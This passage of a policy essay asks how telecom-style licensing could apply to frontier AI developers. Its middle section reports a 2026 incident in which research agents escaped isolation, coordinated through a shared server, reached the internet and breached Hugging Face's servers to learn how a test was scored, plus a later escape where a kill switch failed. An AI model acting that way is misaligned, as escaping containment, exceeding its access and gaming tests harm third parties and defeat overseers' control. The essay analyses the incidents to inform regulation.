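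By then, a hospital might rely on the model to summarise patients' records, or a small company might have built its only product on it. Fable 5's customers lost access on the day the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic. The FCC gave Boomerang Wireless's customers two extra months to find another provider, but it could wait because a subsidised phone plan posed no immediate danger.

Bank regulators require banks to prepare for this problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, expects new banks to prepare for recovery from financial trouble, for "solvent exit" (closing while they can still repay their customers) and for resolution (the orderly handling of a bank that fails). Under the Bank of England's rules, a British bank leaving mobilisation must have a credible analysis of how it would do this.

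A model developer could submit a similar exit plan before it opened its service to more users. The plan might keep an older approved model running, let customers retrieve their data, and identify hospitals and other essential services that would need help switching. Customers could practise switching once or twice a year. The older model would cost money to maintain and wouldn't help if it had the same flaw as the new one. Essential services might therefore also need an arrangement with another developer or a way to work without AI for a few days.

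The notice period should depend on the reason for withdrawing approval. A developer that filed its audit late could have 60 days to correct the problem or move its customers. If criminals were using the model to shut down hospitals, the regulator would have to withdraw approval immediately, even though other hospitals depended on the model. In cases between these extremes, the regulator could bar new customers, reduce the permitted running time or limit access to named users.

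The regulator should conduct its most demanding review before the largest increase in use, because a suspension becomes harder to order as a model gains customers. If a release went from 1,000 users to 50,000 and then to 50 million, the regulator should concentrate its staff on the decision to go beyond 50,000. At that point it would have some evidence from use and could still withdraw the model without disrupting millions of people.

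## Where the comparison with telecommunications fails

A telephone company that applies for a subsidy promises to provide a service, and officials can later check whether it has done so. The developer of a frontier model would mostly promise that certain things will not happen.

### Promising a service and promising no harm

For Starlink's subsidy, the FCC could list the locations that had to receive service and the speed each should get. If engineers test 1,000 randomly chosen locations from that list and 950 get the promised speed, coverage is about 95%. The estimate works because the list is complete and everyone agrees on how to measure speed.

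Nobody can list every way a model might cause harm, so testers have nothing comparable to sample from. Complaints are also less useful than in telecommunications, because a household without broadband knows which company is responsible, while the victim of a cyberattack may not know that a model was involved.

A regulator could instead ask the developer for promises about its conduct, which inspectors can measure. It might promise, for example, that someone with authority to stop a test will answer every security alert within 15 minutes. An inspector could set off 100 alerts at random times and count how many get an answer in time. This would show whether the developer keeps its promise, but not whether a quick answer is enough to prevent harm.

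### A guarantee smaller than the loss

When a subsidised network fails, the fund can often recover its money, though households may wait years longer for service, as they did in the areas LTD and Starlink had won. The Institute for Law & AI says that most of the risk from advanced AI falls on people who had no say in it, while developers and their customers get most of the benefit.

A letter of credit suits a broadband subsidy because the FCC knows the most it can lose, which is the money it has paid out. An AI regulator has no known maximum loss. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion provides a $2 billion guarantee, and its model then causes $100 billion in damage. The guarantee would cover 2% of the loss. Even if the victims could also take everything else the company owned, they would recover only 10%.

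The shortfall also weakens the developer's reason to be careful. Say a $300 million security programme would cut the chance of this disaster from 2% to 1%:

saving to society = 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

saving to the developer = 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

Society would gain from the programme, but the developer would lose $200 million by paying for it. The developer would break even only if it had $30 billion to lose.

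Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has no obvious reason to underestimate what insurers can cover. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft and other technology giants could pay that much themselves, but smaller developers might not be able to.

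Actual cover seems to be far lower. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, relayed a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person said the figure was too high. That would pay 0.3% of the $100 billion loss in the example, and losses could be larger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone. If a model helped someone start a comparable epidemic, no developer could pay for the losses.

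### Insurance and lawsuits

Insurers could still make developers safer by charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Tech Policy Press credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw a less hopeful lesson from cyber insurance and doubt that making developers pay for harm is the best route to safety. Trout and colleagues favour insurance but acknowledge that, after an incident, insurers and their customers sometimes rely on lawyers more than safety engineers and hide findings that could count against them in court.

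For now, insurers are reducing their coverage of AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

Trout and colleagues use nuclear power as a model for covering catastrophic losses. If an American reactor melts down, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Under the same arrangement, a $100 billion AI disaster would leave taxpayers with about $86.5 billion. The main advantage may be in preventing accidents, because companies that share each other's losses have a reason to monitor each other. But nuclear operators need a licence as well as insurance.

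Lawsuits also lose their effect once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the developer. An essay in Noema proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to address this. One version would apply them to near misses. If an incident that did $10 million of damage had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster, a court could add $100 million to the award. The company would then face the penalty while it could still pay. But the penalty would depend on an estimate of that chance, and a jury that put it at one in a hundred would add $1 billion instead.

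California's SB 53 limits financial penalties to $1 million and does not focus on making developers liable for harm, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Larger penalties and shared insurance would improve developers' incentives, but before a model's release a regulator would still need evidence that a catastrophe was unlikely.

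### The Hugging Face incident

Telecommunications regulators can wait until a company is ready to start its service because an unbuilt network harms no one. But an AI model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into another company's computers.

The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release. OpenAI ran many copies of it as agents, which can use software and take a long series of actions without help. Most copies were supposed to work alone, without internet access.

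In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on a server that supplied software to the agents. Other agents found such notes and replied, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant it was.

OpenAI's technical report describes another chance to stop the test. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents taking a cybersecurity test. They decided the test could continue. A week later, the agents overloaded the server and it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July.

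The agents set up a new message board the next day. They were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that involved breaking into software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and some may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to want information about how the test was scored. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds.

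Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They gained nothing, because the scoring software did not run the check they were trying to evade.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own monitoring led it to investigate on 19 July, and it connected the two events the next day. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

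Both accounts depend on information from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not investigate how the company had responded to earlier warnings, so the account of that response comes from OpenAI. It is unflattering, which makes it more believable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

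The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control* describes similar incidents: three tests in which Anthropic's Claude obtained internet access, a British government evaluation in which models created fake identities and attempted actions associated with cyberattacks, and an external test in which a configuration error put a Meta system online.

### Training and internal use

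Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The main model's developer was never going to release it, so would not have applied for approval. OpenAI released the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July after the government had reviewed it. Within days, copies of Sol with fewer safeguards were taking part in the attack from inside OpenAI's test. Officials reviewing the public version would have learned little about what those copies might do.

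Approval therefore needs to cover some activity inside the company. But a regulator cannot demand test results before it allows any testing, and reviewing every experiment would overwhelm it. It could instead license the facility and its procedures. A developer would get standing permission to train and test models above a compute threshold, under conditions that limit what an escaped agent could reach. The FCC's experimental licences work in a similar way.

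To get such a licence, the developer might have to let outside experts use the best available model to try to break out of its test environment. Such experts might have noticed that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents shared a server that could connect to the internet. The developer would then need separate permission before it used a new model widely in-house, for example to write the code that runs its security systems.

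The licence would have to cover training as well as tests. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September another internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter on internet address lookups. It also reports that a kill switch failed.

After an incident, the regulator would need to know whether the developer had fixed the cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate such cases, including whether the agents tried to deceive people and whether particular training encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so the licence might allow low-risk work to resume after the first findings. The licence should also give investigators a right of access, since Wijk and colleagues had only the access OpenAI agreed to give.

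These rules would also delay safety researchers, who use the same facilities. A badly drafted rule could stop a developer from finding out what its model can do.

### Permission that nobody can take back

The FCC can order a radio station off the air, and Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because the model ran on servers it controlled. But a regulator that approves the publication of a model's weights gives up the power to withdraw the model. A regulator could also lose that power if someone stole weights the developer meant to keep private.

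Delay is probably the best substitute for recall. The developer could offer the model through its own servers for six months before publishing the weights. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a serious flaw is found during this period, and that the flaw would cause a harm of 100 if the weights were already public but only 10 if the developer could withdraw the model. Waiting then reduces the expected harm by 4.5 (5% of 90), which justifies the delay if the losses from waiting are smaller than that. If the chance is 2%, the reduction is only 1.8.

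Testers would have to spend those months on copies retrained without safeguards, because ordinary use of the hosted model would not reveal the flaws that matter.

Foreign developers are also harder to control than foreign radio stations. A radio signal weakens with distance, so a national regulator can deal with most interference by licensing transmitters in its own territory, but a model's weights work equally well anywhere. The regulator can require foreign companies to get approval before they sell access to local customers, and can bar domestic cloud companies from hosting an unapproved model. But it cannot stop a developer in another country from publishing weights, or prevent every download.

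OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. If it is right, national approval would mainly give hospitals, banks and software companies time to repair their systems. Lasting control would require governments to agree on common limits and be able to check that others kept them.

### Rules designed to let companies in

In 2000, the FCC rejected South Dakota's rule that carriers had to provide service before they could be designated for subsidies, objecting that it kept newcomers out. Designation is meant to bring service, and often competition, to places that lack it, so an FCC official who is unsure about an application has good reason to give the newcomer a chance. A safety regulator deliberately keeps some applicants out, so when it is equally unsure, it may have good reason to make the applicant wait.

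Spectrum licences also ration scarce frequencies, which is why they carry deadlines. Releasing one AI model does not use up anything that another model needs. A release deadline would therefore serve no purpose, and it could push a developer to launch before finishing its safety work. An AI licence should let a developer take longer over a safety milestone without penalty, as long as the developer does not expand use in the meantime.

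Equipment certification is the closest match because it protects other people from interference. But it depends on reliable tests, which do not yet exist for a model's dangerous abilities.

### What a regulator could keep

Several tools from telecommunications regulation still work if the regulator applies them to the developer's security and incident response. The table gives a possible use for each tool and what it might have changed at OpenAI.

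| Tool | Version for a frontier developer | Possible effect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Showing of capability | Staff detect and stop a staged escape while an inspector watches | Might have revealed that warnings did not reach the right leaders |
| Showing of commitment | A named executive signs the rules for stopping a test and answers for breaches | Someone senior would have had to account for the decision to continue on 27 June |
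| Criteria fixed in advance | Any unapproved internet access stops the work | Training would have stopped in late May |
| Milestones | Outside experts check the isolation before testing resumes or expands | OpenAI could not have restarted on 7 July without a check of the repaired server |
| Serious checks before others rely on the approval | The main review comes before the service reaches millions of people | None, because the research model had no outside users |

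An affidavit by itself would prove little, since OpenAI could have sworn sincerely in June that it kept its test agents isolated. The inspector therefore needs to watch the security team work, just as the FCC wanted evidence of Western Wireless's ability as well as its willingness.

### Would this be enough to start with?

A supporter of starting with these tools could point out that many of the failures at OpenAI were ordinary. Agents shared login details, staff let a test continue after an alert, and a team's observations did not reach the people who could act on them. Inspectors can look for such failures without knowing how to prove that a model is safe. If Congress waited for that proof, developers might work for years with no compulsory checks. Inspections would also produce the records of incidents and near misses that officials need to write better criteria.

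The opposing argument is that a regulator can learn from failures only if society can survive them. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI would also probably have passed an inspection of its written procedures in June, because it had isolated test environments, network controls and monitoring. The agents got past these partly through previously unknown software flaws. In August OpenAI promised stricter isolation, and in September another model escaped. Official approval based on an inspection of procedures could persuade customers that a model was safe when the regulator had checked only how its developer was organised.

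The choice between these arguments should depend on how dangerous the model is. If the worst plausible misuse is fraud, and the developer can switch the model off, the regulator could reasonably start by requiring security, stopping rules and incident reports, and add requirements as it learned more. If testers have watched a model break into well-defended networks, good procedures are not enough, and the regulator should be ready to refuse its wider release, especially the publication of its weights. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face's production systems by July 2026, so a law that began with the lighter requirements would be too weak for some of the first models it covered.
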